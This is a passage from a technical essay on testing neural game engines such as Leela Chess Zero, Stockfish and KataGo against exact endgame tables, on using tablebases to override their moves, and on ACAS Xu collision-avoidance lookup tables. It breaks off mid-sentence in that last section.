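Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero 0.27 on nine endings. They counted symmetrical positions once and kept every won or drawn position in which at least one legal move would spoil the result. They compared two networks from the same training run. The weak one, saved after 60 updates from random play, had a self-play rating of 1717, and the strong one had a rating of 3062. Haque (2021) added longer searches in a master's thesis with the same title. The last four columns give the number of mistakes.

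| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Weak network alone | Strong network alone | Strong, 400 simulations | Strong, 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces (pawn, queen or rook against nothing) | 54,031 | 568 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
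| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

Across 20.6 million four-piece positions, the weak network erred in about 10 per cent and the strong one in 0.23 per cent. A search of 400 simulations cut the strong network's mistakes from 47,581 to 714, and 1,600 simulations cut them to 89. Search did not make up for poor training, as the weak network still made about 80,000 mistakes with 1,600 simulations, more than the strong network made without search.

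Leela's network has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each legal move, and the value estimates the result of the position. Without search, Leela plays the move with the highest probability. With search, it runs a number of simulations, each of which follows one line of play a little further and evaluates the position at the end. At each step, a simulation follows the move a with the largest value of

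Q(s, a) + C · P(a | s) · √N / (1 + N(s, a)),

where Q is the average value found so far after move a, P is the policy's probability for it, N(s, a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves, and C is a constant. The second term shrinks as a move gets more visits, so in a long search the value estimates decide the outcome. If those estimates are wrong, the search can replace a good move with a bad one.

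Haque and colleagues found several such positions. In one, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2 against a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The policy gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability (0.356 against 0.348), but the value output scored the king move slightly higher (0.146 against 0.105), and every search up to 1,600 simulations chose the king move. The win depends on a line in which both pawns become queens and White then wins the black queen with a series of checks. At about 2,200 simulations the search began to reach positions that the network correctly evaluated as won, and from 2,700 it chose the pawn move.

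The thesis contains a more extreme case, with queen and rook against queen. The network without search chose a winning rook move, and so did searches of up to 36 simulations. From 37 to 80,187 simulations, the search chose moves that only draw, and after that it settled on a different winning move. More search usually helps, but an auditor can't assume that a player that passes with a short search will also pass with a longer one.

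Haque and colleagues also looked at which positions were hard, grouping won positions by their distance to mate and drawn ones by the longest distance to mate after a losing move. Without search, the network made more mistakes at distances with few positions, even very short ones, probably because such positions were also rare in the training games, though nobody counted them there. With search, the few remaining mistakes were all at longer distances. In the longest win with queen and rook against queen, which takes 131 single moves, the network still found a winning first move without search.

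### Five pieces and what a sample can miss

Testing every position soon takes too much computing time. The queen against queen ending alone took thirty days for four search settings, so for queen and rook against queen Haque drew a random 1 per cent sample. He removed illegal positions, lost ones and those without a real choice, which left 830,716. The strong network erred in 1.86 per cent of these without search and in 0.028 per cent with 1,600 simulations. Without search, it erred much more often in drawn positions (5.19 per cent) than in won ones (1.14 per cent).

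A random sample of this size measures the overall error rate very well but misses most of the individual mistakes. An error rate of 0.028 per cent corresponds to about 230 mistakes in the sample and some 23,000 in the whole ending. Even a sample with no mistakes would be weak evidence that the player makes none. If M mistakes are scattered through a table, a 1 per cent sample misses all of them with probability 0.99^M. For the 89 mistakes left in the four-piece endings, that probability is 41 per cent. The table would have to contain about 300 mistakes for the sample to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

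*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29 without search on the complete tables for four three-piece and seven four-piece endings, and on 1 per cent samples of six five-piece endings in which White has two pieces against a pawn. Stockfish erred in 1.47 per cent of won positions and 1.67 per cent of drawn ones. Leela erred in 1.32 per cent of won positions and 1.07 per cent of drawn ones.

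These averages count each sampled five-piece position once, although it stands for about a hundred. Weighting the samples accordingly changes the comparison:

| | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Won positions, as published | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| Won positions, samples scaled up | 1.40% | 1.65% |
| Drawn positions, as published | 1.67% | 1.07% |
| Drawn positions, samples scaled up | 2.58% | 1.83% |

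Leela has the lower published error rate in won positions, but Stockfish's is lower after the correction. Neither average describes endgames in general, because both depend on which endings the auditor chose. The differences between endings are far larger than the difference between the engines. In drawn positions with queen against rook, Stockfish erred 9.6 per cent of the time and Leela 4.6 per cent. With bishop and knight against pawn, Stockfish erred in 4.3 per cent of won positions and 7.5 per cent of drawn ones, and Leela in 3.4 and 3.6 per cent. With rook against a bare king, Stockfish made no mistakes and Leela made 23.

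These figures probably understate the strength of both engines. Sadmine and colleagues wanted players of similar strength and used a rating of 2850 for both, the highest that Stockfish's rating setting allowed. That setting makes the engine play below full strength. Leela's results also look weak next to the earlier audit. With rook against rook, the strong network of 2021 made 252 mistakes, while the Leela of 2023 made 9,150 on a similar number of positions. The most likely explanation is a weaker network, though the 2023 paper does not name the one it used. The paper also doesn't explain what Stockfish's "policy" is. Stockfish's network scores positions instead of proposing moves, so the term presumably refers to the move that leads to the best-scoring position.

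Sadmine and colleagues also let each engine search 400 nodes (positions) on four sets of four-piece positions, chosen because the engines' error rates differed significantly on them. Both engines made far fewer mistakes, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish. But 400 nodes is a lot for Leela, which evaluates each one with a large network, and almost nothing for Stockfish, which normally searches millions a second.

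Sadmine and colleagues left out positions with castling or *en passant* rights. This hardly affects the averages, since such positions are rare and only one of their seventeen endings has the pawns of both colours that *en passant* requires. They also set the move counter to zero everywhere, so their results don't show how either engine plays when a draw under the fifty-move rule is close. They skipped lost positions too, which was reasonable because every move there passes the value test, but the audit therefore did not measure how long the engines can delay a loss.

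Neither chess audit checked whether an engine that kept a winning position would ever go on to win the game. This is a larger omission, and Haque and colleagues list it among their questions for future work.

### KataGo against an exact Go solver

Go has no endgame tables, because the board fills up instead of emptying. But late in a game, stones that can no longer be captured may divide the board into separate regions. A solver can analyze each region separately and combine the results using combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games made of independent parts. Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on puzzles with boards divided this way.

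The main set consisted of 22 published problems in which it is White's turn and White can win by half a point. KataGo's strong network found a winning move 58.2 per cent of the time on its own, and 73.6 per cent with a search of 100 visits, which are much like Leela's simulations. Another 126 positions came from perfect games that the solver played from adapted versions of nine of the problems. KataGo did better on these, finding a winning move 94.3 per cent of the time without search and 98.3 per cent with it, partly because many of the positions had between four and ten winning moves.

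Longer searches did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller repeatedly doubled the limit from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, KataGo never found the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits. The talk reports that KataGo estimated its chance of winning there at around 30 to 34 per cent, although the position was a certain win. Husna and Müller found that KataGo had not learned the relative values of some similar-looking moves and often chose a simple capture worth slightly less.

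They then had KataGo play White against the solver from positions in the perfect games that White should win. KataGo won 109 of 120 games (90.8 per cent), well below its success rate on single moves, as one would expect when a player needs several correct moves in a row. The 11 losses may come from fewer than 11 separate weaknesses, because many starting positions belong to the same few games, and an early one can lead to the same difficult position as a later one. The solver generated the positions by playing well on both sides, so the results are weak evidence of how KataGo plays after its own mistakes.

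### Connect Four, Chomp and language models

Most recent tests of learned players on solved games use small games instead of chess endings. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style players for Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid and every square below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top left corner loses. Some of the trained players learned only from self-play, while others were also given a solver's best moves for some positions during training. Kong and colleagues compared the trained players' moves with the solver's best moves in 60 self-play games per player and in a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

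| Player | Games with no departure from the solver | Matching moves in games | Matching moves in sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, self-play | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four, with solver's help | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9×10, self-play | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10, with solver's help | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11, self-play | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
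| Chomp 10×11, with solver's help | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

The Connect Four figures use a stricter standard than the chess ones because the solver's score includes the distance to the end of the game, so a slower win counts as a departure. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses the same solver to grade its own players and describes this comparison as particularly strict. Some of the departures must still have been real mistakes. The self-play player went on to win from 117 of the 814 positions where it was to move and the solver listed it as lost, which is possible only if the opponent gave the win away.

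The two Chomp players trained with the solver's help show that either kind of test can mislead. On the larger board, the player made no mistakes in 60 complete games but failed in 6 of 35 positions reached by random moves. On the smaller board, the player was right in all 34 sampled positions but made at least one mistake in 26 of its 60 games. A player with an error rate of several per cent could still get a perfect score on so few positions.

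Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator to take a picture of a board and draw the next move on it. In Connect Four positions graded by an exact solver, it kept the win 67.5 per cent of the time, or 76.4 per cent when they read the move from the first step of generating the image. A simple rule that looked one move ahead kept the win 60.4 per cent of the time.

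Tests of language models at chess rarely use a tablebase. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) rates each model from 32 games against eight chess engines, which measures playing strength but doesn't identify the mistakes. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) compares models' moves with a single reference move and reports exact matches in 10.3 per cent of rook endings and 13.3 per cent of pawn endings. Those figures could greatly understate how often the models' moves preserve the result, since many positions have several equally good moves. Over 30 per cent of draws in the *ChessArena* (2025) games came from the move limit or from too few pieces being left to mate. This suggests many models have trouble finishing a game, which the value test alone would not detect.

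It would be easy to test language models directly against a tablebase. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025) suggests asking them for the best move according to the Syzygy tables, but its experiments included no such questions. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes a test of language models on smaller games. The test uses exact best moves for tic-tac-toe and Nim, leaving out states in which every legal move is optimal. For Connect Four, it uses win rates instead because exact values are harder to compute.

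### From an error rate to a lost game

A small error rate can still matter over a whole game. If a player errs in 1.3 per cent of positions, about Leela's published rate in won positions in 2023, and needs 20 moves to win, its chance of making no errors is 0.987²⁰, or about 77 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. It would therefore make at least one error in about 23 per cent of such games.

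But errors in a game are not independent, because one position resembles the next. If the player errs in 1.3 per cent of the positions that arise in its games, it makes an average of 0.26 errors per game over 20 moves. The share of games containing an error could then be anywhere from 1.3 per cent, if the errors all fall in games where every move is wrong, to 26 per cent, if no game contains more than one.

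Errors do cluster in certain kinds of position. Sadmine and colleagues recorded whether White could capture Black's last pawn. From their counts for won positions with rook against pawn, Stockfish erred about 1.2 per cent of the time when the pawn was under attack and 4.5 per cent when it was safe. A game in which the pawn stays safe for many moves therefore carries a much higher risk of error than the average rate suggests. With queen and rook against pawn, the pattern was reversed, and errors were about five times as likely when the pawn was under attack.

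The audits also give every position in a table equal weight, although some positions arise often in real games and most never do. A player will therefore do better in games than its audit suggests if the positions it plays badly rarely arise, and worse if they are common. An opponent can also try to steer games toward those positions.

Suppose the player errs independently in 1.3 per cent of positions, and the opponent knows which ones. Each turn the opponent can choose among five replies, each leading to a different position, and can pick one that leads to a mistake if there is one. Over 20 turns that makes 100 positions, and the probability that the player errs in at least one of them is 1 − 0.987¹⁰⁰, or about 73 per cent. An opponent who plans several moves ahead could do better still. An opponent whose position is already lost against perfect play can choose replies this way without risking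 a worse result, since every reply loses anyway.

To exploit the player's errors, an opponent needs to know where they are. Someone with a copy of the player and a table can find them by recomputing the game with the player's moves fixed. Others can find them by trial and error, as researchers have done against KataGo on the full board. A player's results against ordinary and hostile opponents can differ greatly, as they did for the hand-set rook network in Garrido Merchán's study.

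Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network that plays without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, they report that it earned a Lichess rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, but also that people resign lost games that programs play on, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. They also warn that opponents might find weaknesses through repeated play, because the network always gives the same answer to the same position.

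### What must stay fixed about the player

All these tests treat the player as a policy, which gives one answer for each state. Many trained players do not work that way, so an auditor has to decide exactly what to test.

Time limits are one source of variation, because a program completes more simulations in the same time on a faster or less busy computer. In the queen and rook ending described earlier, a change from 36 simulations to 37 turned a winning move into a drawing one. An auditor should therefore fix the number of simulations instead of the number of seconds. With its default number of threads, Leela could still choose different moves on repeated runs. Haque had to restrict it to one thread to get consistent results, so strictly speaking, the audit covers only that setting.

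Leela's network takes past positions as input as well as the current one. It may therefore choose different moves in two games that have reached the same board, and an audit that presents the board on its own tests only one of those cases. An auditor can't test every possible history, but can take positions from real games, present them with and without their earlier moves, and count how often the answer changes. If it changes often, the error rate for isolated positions is a poor guide to the error rate in complete games.

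The network of Ruoss and colleagues receives the pieces, the side to move and the move counter, but no earlier positions, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time. When it is winning easily, it also tends to make moves that bring the win no closer, because many moves get almost the same top score and it does not carry a plan over from one move to the next.

A player whose choice of moves is partly random needs repeated tests in each position. Husna and Müller ran each KataGo experiment five times and averaged the results, which gives a fair estimate of the success rate but can easily miss a rare mistake in a particular position. A player that blunders 5 per cent of the time in some position will still pass 20 tests in a row there about 36 per cent of the time. An auditor would need 59 correct answers in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the blunder rate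 in that position is below 5 per cent. If the player's move probabilities are available, reading them directly takes much less work.

This kind of variation can be large. Razlighi and colleagues' image generator solved 56.0 per cent of chess puzzles in a single attempt and 85.4 per cent in at least one of eight attempts. So in at least 29 per cent of the puzzles, the same model gave both right and wrong answers. Taking the most common answer raised its score to 63.8 per cent, so for an audit, the model with voting is a different player from the model without it.

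A trained network may treat a position and its mirror image differently, so symmetry is another shortcut that works for the table but is not always safe for testing the player. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that language models' scores for a chess position sometimes changed by more than the value of three pawns when the position was mirrored or the colours were swapped. Haque tested only one position from each symmetrical group and left consistency within groups for later work. An audit that claims to cover every position has to test the player on each version separately, which can take up to sixteen times as many tests in endings without pawns.

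The auditor must also include any code that changes the player's moves. In games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues chose the first five moves partly at random to add variety. They also added a check that treats a move as a draw if it would repeat a position for the third time. When the network rated its five best moves all above 99 per cent, and Stockfish confirmed this, they played the one Stockfish ranked highest. The 2895 rating belongs to the network and this extra code together, so an audit of the network alone would not give the error rate of the player that earned it.

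## Overriding the learned player during play

An audit finds a player's errors but leaves them in place. An override prevents them in every state the table covers. Whenever it is the learned player's turn, the surrounding program goes through these steps:

1. Check that the table covers the current state s. For the Syzygy tables, the position must have few enough pieces and no castling rights.
2. For every legal move a, work out the resulting state T(s, a) and look up its value.
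3. Keep the moves for which −v(T(s, a)) = v(s) and remove the others.
4. Let the learned player choose among the remaining moves, or play one that the table selects.

At least one move always remains, because v(s) is the value of the best move. In a lost position they all remain.

The programmer also has to decide what the program does when a lookup fails, for example because a missing file leaves one move without a value. If another move is a known win, the program can still restrict the player to known wins, since no move can be better. If the best known move only draws, the program can remove the known losses, but the move without a value might win or lose, so forbidding it guarantees the draw but may give up a win.

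Stockfish handles this more simply. If any lookup in the distance files fails, it tries the files that contain only results. If that fails too, it ranks all moves equally and removes none, although its search can still look up positions in any files it can read. The game goes on normally, so the user may not notice that the override is off. Missing files are a realistic problem because the seven-piece set has 1,511 files. According to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, some computers don't let a program open that many at once by default.

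*Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, the manual for the widely used programming library python-chess, warns that the result of reading a corrupted file is undefined. A corrupted file is worse than a missing one because the library may return a wrong value without an error, and then no fallback starts.

### Filtering before or after the choice

A similar method in reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding good outcomes, is called shielding. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues started from a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. They treated the environment as an opponent and computed the states from which an agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that keep the agent in those states.

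A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Both versions keep the agent safe if the model is correct, but they can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a player chooses a losing move with probability 0.5 and two drawing moves, A and B, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. If the shield removes the losing move first and rescales the other probabilities, the player chooses A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. If the shield waits for the choice and replaces the losing move with A, the move played is A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent.

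Filtering first also saves computation for a player that searches. If 1,200 of 1,600 simulations go into a move that the table then rejects, only 400 have gone into the alternatives. Filtering afterwards, however, works with any program that returns a move, and it records how often the player would have erred.

Either way, the value of the position never falls. That is enough to hold a draw but not to win. An override that checks only values would have approved every move of the player that shuttled between W2 and B2.

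### How chess engines force progress

In *syzygy question (for Ronald)*, lucasart asked whether looking up results during the search would be enough. Ronald de Man answered that all won positions would then look the same, and the engine would draw games it should win. A contributor to *How texel probes endgame tablebases* points out that in the ending of rook and two pawns against rook, almost every move keeps the win, including many pointless rook moves.

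The override could always play the move with the shortest distance to the next capture or pawn move. This makes progress, but it often looks ugly, since the quickest way to reach a capture may be to give a piece away. Stockfish therefore leaves the choice to its search for as long as that is safe. It treats winning moves as equally good if

c + d ≤ 99,

where c is the fifty-move counter and d is the distance to the next capture or pawn move, counting the move under consideration. The limit is 99 instead of 100 because the stored distances can be off by one.

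Suppose c is 60, and three moves would force mate if there were no fifty-move rule. Their distances are 21, 35 and 45, so the totals are 81, 95 and 105. Stockfish lets its search choose between the first two and ranks the third below them. If the search keeps choosing moves that make no progress, c rises until only moves that do make progress stay within the limit.

The opponent could claim a draw by repetition long before then. De Man dealt with this in April 2018, in a change described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180418-1646* (2018). Once any position has occurred twice since the last capture or pawn move, Stockfish ranks winning moves strictly by distance. The distance then falls on every turn, so the repeated position can't come up again and the win is preserved, although the search can still waste some moves.

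This protection depends on both the distance files and the game's history. Without the distance files, Stockfish can still remove moves that spoil the result, but De Man notes that this cannot guarantee progress. Fathom, a library that makes Stockfish's lookup code available to other engines, lacks the history. Fathom's developer confirms in *Syzygy and draw by repetition* that its move ranking ignores repetitions, mainly because the library has to work with any engine. A programmer who relies on Fathom alone could build an override that allows a move into a drawn repetition.

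Leela Chess Zero gained access to distances in the version after the one that threw away won endings. mooskagh announced support for both kinds of file in *v0.18.0 rc1*. Leela's current program, Lc0, has an option that restricts the network to the winning moves with the shortest distance, as described in *Engine parameters*. The option is off by default, so the network still has some freedom in how it wins.

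In *Lc0 19.1 Cuda*, one user reported that Leela, with six-piece tables, shuffled its pieces or gave up material in won endings, then usually stopped just in time to win. The user suspected that the move counter was responsible. This would fit an override that allows idle moves until they risk a draw under the fifty-move rule, though it is only one person's impression.

The developers also tried to reduce the shuffling through training. Lc0 (2020) added an output that predicts how many moves remain in the game, so that the search could prefer shorter wins. This prediction can be wrong, unlike a stored distance, but it works in positions that no table covers.

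### The smallest table that corrects a player

A filter needs the value of every position it might meet, even though a strong player seldom needs correcting. If the player is fixed and always gives the same answer in the same state, a list of exceptions can do the same job. Let f₀(s) be the player's move in state s and f(s) the move it should play. The disagreement set is

D = {s : f₀(s) ≠ f(s)}.

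Garrido Merchán proves that the smallest list that makes the player follow f everywhere has exactly one entry for each state in D. Omitting any of these states leaves an error, and no other state needs an entry.

He used such lists in his hand-written networks. Each network scores moves by a few tactical rules, such as completing or blocking a line. For each exception, an extra unit responds only when the whole input matches the stored state, and it adds enough to the correct move's score to outweigh all the rules. The number of exceptions varied greatly between games.

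| Game | States | Exceptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles | 512 | 0 | 0% |
| Connect Four, 4×5 | 104,399 | 751 | 0.72% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 | 1.8% |
| Othello, 4×4 | 45,387 | 2,537 | 5.6% |
| Dots and Boxes, 2×2 | 4,095 | 556 | 13.6% |
| Wythoff's game | 64 | 57 | 89% |

The small Connect Four board has far more states than Dots and Boxes but a much smaller share of exceptions, because looking one move ahead for a completed line is usually a good rule. The corresponding rule in Dots and Boxes is to complete a box whenever possible, but declining a box is sometimes better.

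Wythoff's game is like Nim with two piles, except that a player may also take the same number of objects from both. With up to seven objects in each pile, 57 states are wins for the player to move, and the network stores a move for each of them. The other seven are losses, so the choice of move doesn't matter. But a program that can work out which state a move leads to needs to store only the seven losing states, since it can win from any other state by moving to one of them. The smallest list of corrected moves can therefore be much larger than the smallest table that allows perfect play.

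Garrido Merchán also argues that the number of exceptions can be forced to grow as a game grows. If a network applies k yes-or-no rules to each of m possible moves, it can distinguish at most 2^(km) kinds of state, and without exceptions it must play the same move in every state of the same kind. For Wythoff's game, he argues that no fixed set of simple rules is enough as the piles grow. For most games of practical size, the general limit is too loose to show that exceptions are needed. With five rules and four columns, it is 2²⁰, or about a million, which is ten times the number of states in the small Connect Four game. He therefore presents the other counts as measurements and does not claim that those lists of exceptions are as short as possible.

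The choice of f also affects the count. If two moves both hold a draw and f names the one that the player didn't choose, the state is in D even though the player made no mistake. The list is shortest when f agrees with the player wherever the player's move passes the test. With f chosen this way, the strong Leela network in Haque's audit would need 89 entries for 20.6 million four-piece positions, if it always used 1,600 simulations and the audit's other settings. The program would also have to convert each position to the orientation that Haque tested, because the network may answer differently for the position's mirror image.

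Those 89 entries would preserve every win and draw but not guarantee that Leela completes its wins. In the seven-position game, the policy that circles between W2 and B2 passes every value test, so its list of exceptions would be empty. Adding one entry that sends White from W2 to B1 makes both W2 and B2 wins. To find such an entry, the auditor has to recompute the game with the policy fixed.

Finding a short list also takes a lot of computation. The auditor can leave a state off only after confirming that the player's move there is right, which requires knowing the correct answer for every state. Garrido Merchán found his 751 Connect Four entries by comparing the network with an exact solution of all 104,399 states. He had no such solution for the standard board, so he could not make a list for it.

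If a learned player erred in one of every 10,000 op1 positions, a list of its errors would have about 5 × 10¹⁰ entries. At seven bytes each, enough to identify the position and a replacement move, the list would take up 350 gigabytes, compared with 69 terabytes for the op1 tables. Making the list would require having those tables and running the player on all 5 × 10¹⁴ positions. Retraining the player could then introduce errors that are not on the list but could still be found with the full tables.

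### Does the table make the player redundant?

One objection to overriding the learned player is that anyone with a complete table could discard the player and use the table alone. In an ending the table covers, doing so sacrifices nothing if the only goal is the guaranteed result. The objection is correct for king and rook against king.

A player that knew only the tables couldn't choose its first move, because a game starts with 32 pieces and the complete tables stop at seven. The tables can still help before the game is down to seven pieces, when the search reaches positions they cover. Ajedrecista analysed a ten-piece ending from one of his own games with Stockfish 18, which looked up positions of up to five pieces about 4.5 million times in a search of more than a billion positions.

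Memory is another reason to keep the learned player. The seven-piece tables occupy 17 tebibytes, while Stockfish 18's two networks occupy 131 mebibytes, about 136,000 times less. The tables give exact answers, but only for a tiny fraction of the positions that the networks can estimate.

Saving memory can also slow lookups. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues, in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, compared ways of storing the results of all endings with three to five pieces. Syzygy needed 378 mebibytes, decision diagrams 786, and an uncompressed file about 113,000. But an average Syzygy lookup took about eleven times as long as one in the decision diagrams and thirteen times as long as one in the uncompressed file.

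The difference hardly affects an override, which needs only a few dozen lookups per turn. De Man notes that even very slow drives are good enough for the distance files, since the engine reads them only before its search begins. Speed matters more for lookups inside the search, because the engine may make millions of them. For Leela, these lookups could save time, as one contributor argued in *Leela slowly but surely learning the bishop & knight checkmate*, a discussion started by Jordache (2018). Running Leela's large network takes much longer than scoring a position with a traditional formula.

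The same contributor thought that Leela should not use its network's limited capacity for endings that a table already solves. Jordache replied that what Leela learns from positions with seven pieces or fewer also helps it judge positions with more. Another participant, evalon32, thought this needed to be tested by experiment, but nobody in the discussion had done so. A player trained without those endings would also probably play them badly if a table lookup failed.

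The learned player is still useful in positions the table covers, because several moves often preserve the best possible result. In a drawn position, a trained player may have learned which of the drawing moves causes opponents the most trouble. In a won position, Stockfish searches among the winning moves for the shortest mate, which the Syzygy files do not contain.

### What the tables add to playing strength

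The Stockfish developers have measured the effect by playing ordinary games between two copies of the same version, only one of which could use six-piece tables. Stockfish's *Useful data* gives the results at ten seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move:

| Version | Gain from six-piece tables (Elo) |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 6 | 14.5 ± 1.4 |
| Stockfish 9 | 16.5 ± 1.5 |
| Stockfish 11 | 15.8 ± 1.5 |
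| Stockfish 12 | 7.2 ± 1.4 |
| Stockfish 13 | 11.1 ± 1.4 |
| Stockfish 14 | 7.3 ± 1.4 |
| Stockfish 15 | 2.7 ± 1.4 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | 1.26 ± 1.46 |

The gain fell sharply with Stockfish 12, the first version to score positions with a neural network. In a 50,000-game test of version 17.1, the copy with tables won 13,853, lost 13,671 and drew 22,476, which is about half a point better than an even score for every 275 games. The margin of error runs from a loss of 0.2 rating points to a gain of 2.7, so the tables may have made no difference.

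Uski (2025) shared this result on a chess programming forum in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*. Jörg Oster wondered whether the openings had affected it, because they gave one side a large advantage. Ajedrecista pointed out that about 45 per cent of the games were still drawn, so the openings had not decided every game. In *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, Uski reported a test at six times the time limit that found a gain of 1.77 ± 1.53 over 38,184 games, which makes a small benefit more likely. Uski described it as a test of seven-piece tables, but another forum member said it used six-piece ones.

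In an earlier tournament with a development version of Stockfish 10, four-piece tables added nothing measurable, five-piece tables added about 9 points, and six-piece tables about 20. The engine evidently played the smallest endings well enough without help. Modern engines may need less help partly because their networks were trained on tablebase data, as Guy Russo, another forum member, says. If so, matches with these engines measure only what lookups add during play, not any strength gained from the tables in training.

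None of these tests measures the effect of the override alone, because the copy with tables also used them during its search. Oster suspected that their use in search produced most of the effect. An Elo gain is also a poor measure of a guarantee, since it averages over all games, including the many that never reach a covered ending. If a player must never give away a covered win, the override is useful even when such errors are rare.

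The evidence for Leela is thinner. In *Lc0 v18 rc2 for 2080 Syzygy implementation* (2018), Kai Laskos reported that Leela with tables had won all 400 winning six-piece positions he tried against Stockfish 8, which also had tables. A player that failed in 0.7 per cent of such positions would still have about a 6 per cent chance of winning all 400. Milos, a forum member, objected that correcting Leela's moves in six-piece positions does little to fix its mistakes in earlier endings. Laskos later found that a newer version of Leela gained substantially from six-piece tables in games from ordinary openings, and more than traditional engines did.

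Milos also doubted that lookups inside the search would help much, because Leela averages the results of its simulations. Suppose the opponent has ten replies to a move. One is a win for the opponent according to the table, and the network scores the other nine at +0.8 for Leela. After one simulation of each reply, the average is (9 × 0.8 − 1) / 10 = +0.62, although the move's true value is −1. The average falls only as later simulations concentrate on the winning reply. A search that used the opponent's best reply instead of an average would reject the move immediately. Lc0 now has an option, on by default, that passes exact results back this way when the search reaches the end of a game.

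## When the rules are a model of the world: aircraft collision-avoidance tables

Aircraft engineers use tables much like those for chess endgames to decide what an aircraft should do when another one comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration leads the development of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems meant to replace TCAS, which large passenger aircraft already carry. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, issues instructions to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also issue instructions to turn. Researchers have trained neural networks to copy the ACAS Xu table, so they can check the networks against it. But the table depends on assumptions about how aircraft move, and unlike the rules of chess, those assumptions can be wrong.

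### How the ACAS Xu table is computed

The table for turns covers an encounter between the drone and one other aircraft, called the intruder. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes a state by seven quantities: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no action, and turns to the left or right at 1.5 (weak) or 3 (strong) degrees per second.

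Chess positions are discrete, so a tablebase can have an entry for each one. Distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so the designers of a collision-avoidance table have to choose a grid of sample values. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the tables with 41 distances, 39 directions, 39 headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 times. That makes nearly 90 million grid points for each of the five previous advisories. The grid is still coarse, since neighbouring directions are on average more than nine degrees apart, which is over 3,000 feet sideways at a distance of 20,000 feet. The system tries to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

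In chess, a move leads to exactly one known position. An advisory can have many results, because the pilot may react late and the intruder may turn. The designers therefore use a Markov decision process, in which chance helps determine the next state. Let R(s, a) be the immediate reward for advisory a in state s, usually zero or negative, and P(s′ | s, a) the assumed probability that s′ comes next. The score of the advisory is then

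Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum covers all next states s′ and the maximum all advisories a′. Dynamic programming computes these scores, and the system issues the advisory with the highest one.

The chess equation assumes the opponent's best reply, whereas the collision-avoidance equation averages over the intruder's possible movements, weighted by their probability. A chess win is therefore guaranteed against every opponent, but a good collision-avoidance score only means good results on average, and only if the probabilities are right.

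Designers also choose the goal. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) explains that a near mid-air collision has a large negative value, and an advisory has a small one because pilots lose patience with a system that constantly interrupts them. Suppose a collision subtracts 10,000 points and an advisory subtracts one. An advisory is then worth issuing if it lowers the probability of a collision by more than one in 10,000. If designers set the collision penalty at 1,000 instead, they would get a different table, which would also be optimal for its own goal.

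A chess program knows the position exactly, but a drone has to estimate its state from imperfect sensors. ACAS Xu handles this by considering several possible states sᵢ, each with a weight b(sᵢ), and choosing the advisory with the largest value of

Σ b(sᵢ) · Q(sᵢ, a).

For this it needs the scores of all the advisories. A list of the best advisory in each state would not be enough.

### What happens between grid points

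A real encounter almost never falls exactly on a grid point. Julian and colleagues use the nearest one, which makes the advice change abruptly halfway between two points. ACAS Xa instead averages the scores of the surrounding points, giving more weight to closer ones. This is smoother but can go wrong in another way, as an invented example shows:

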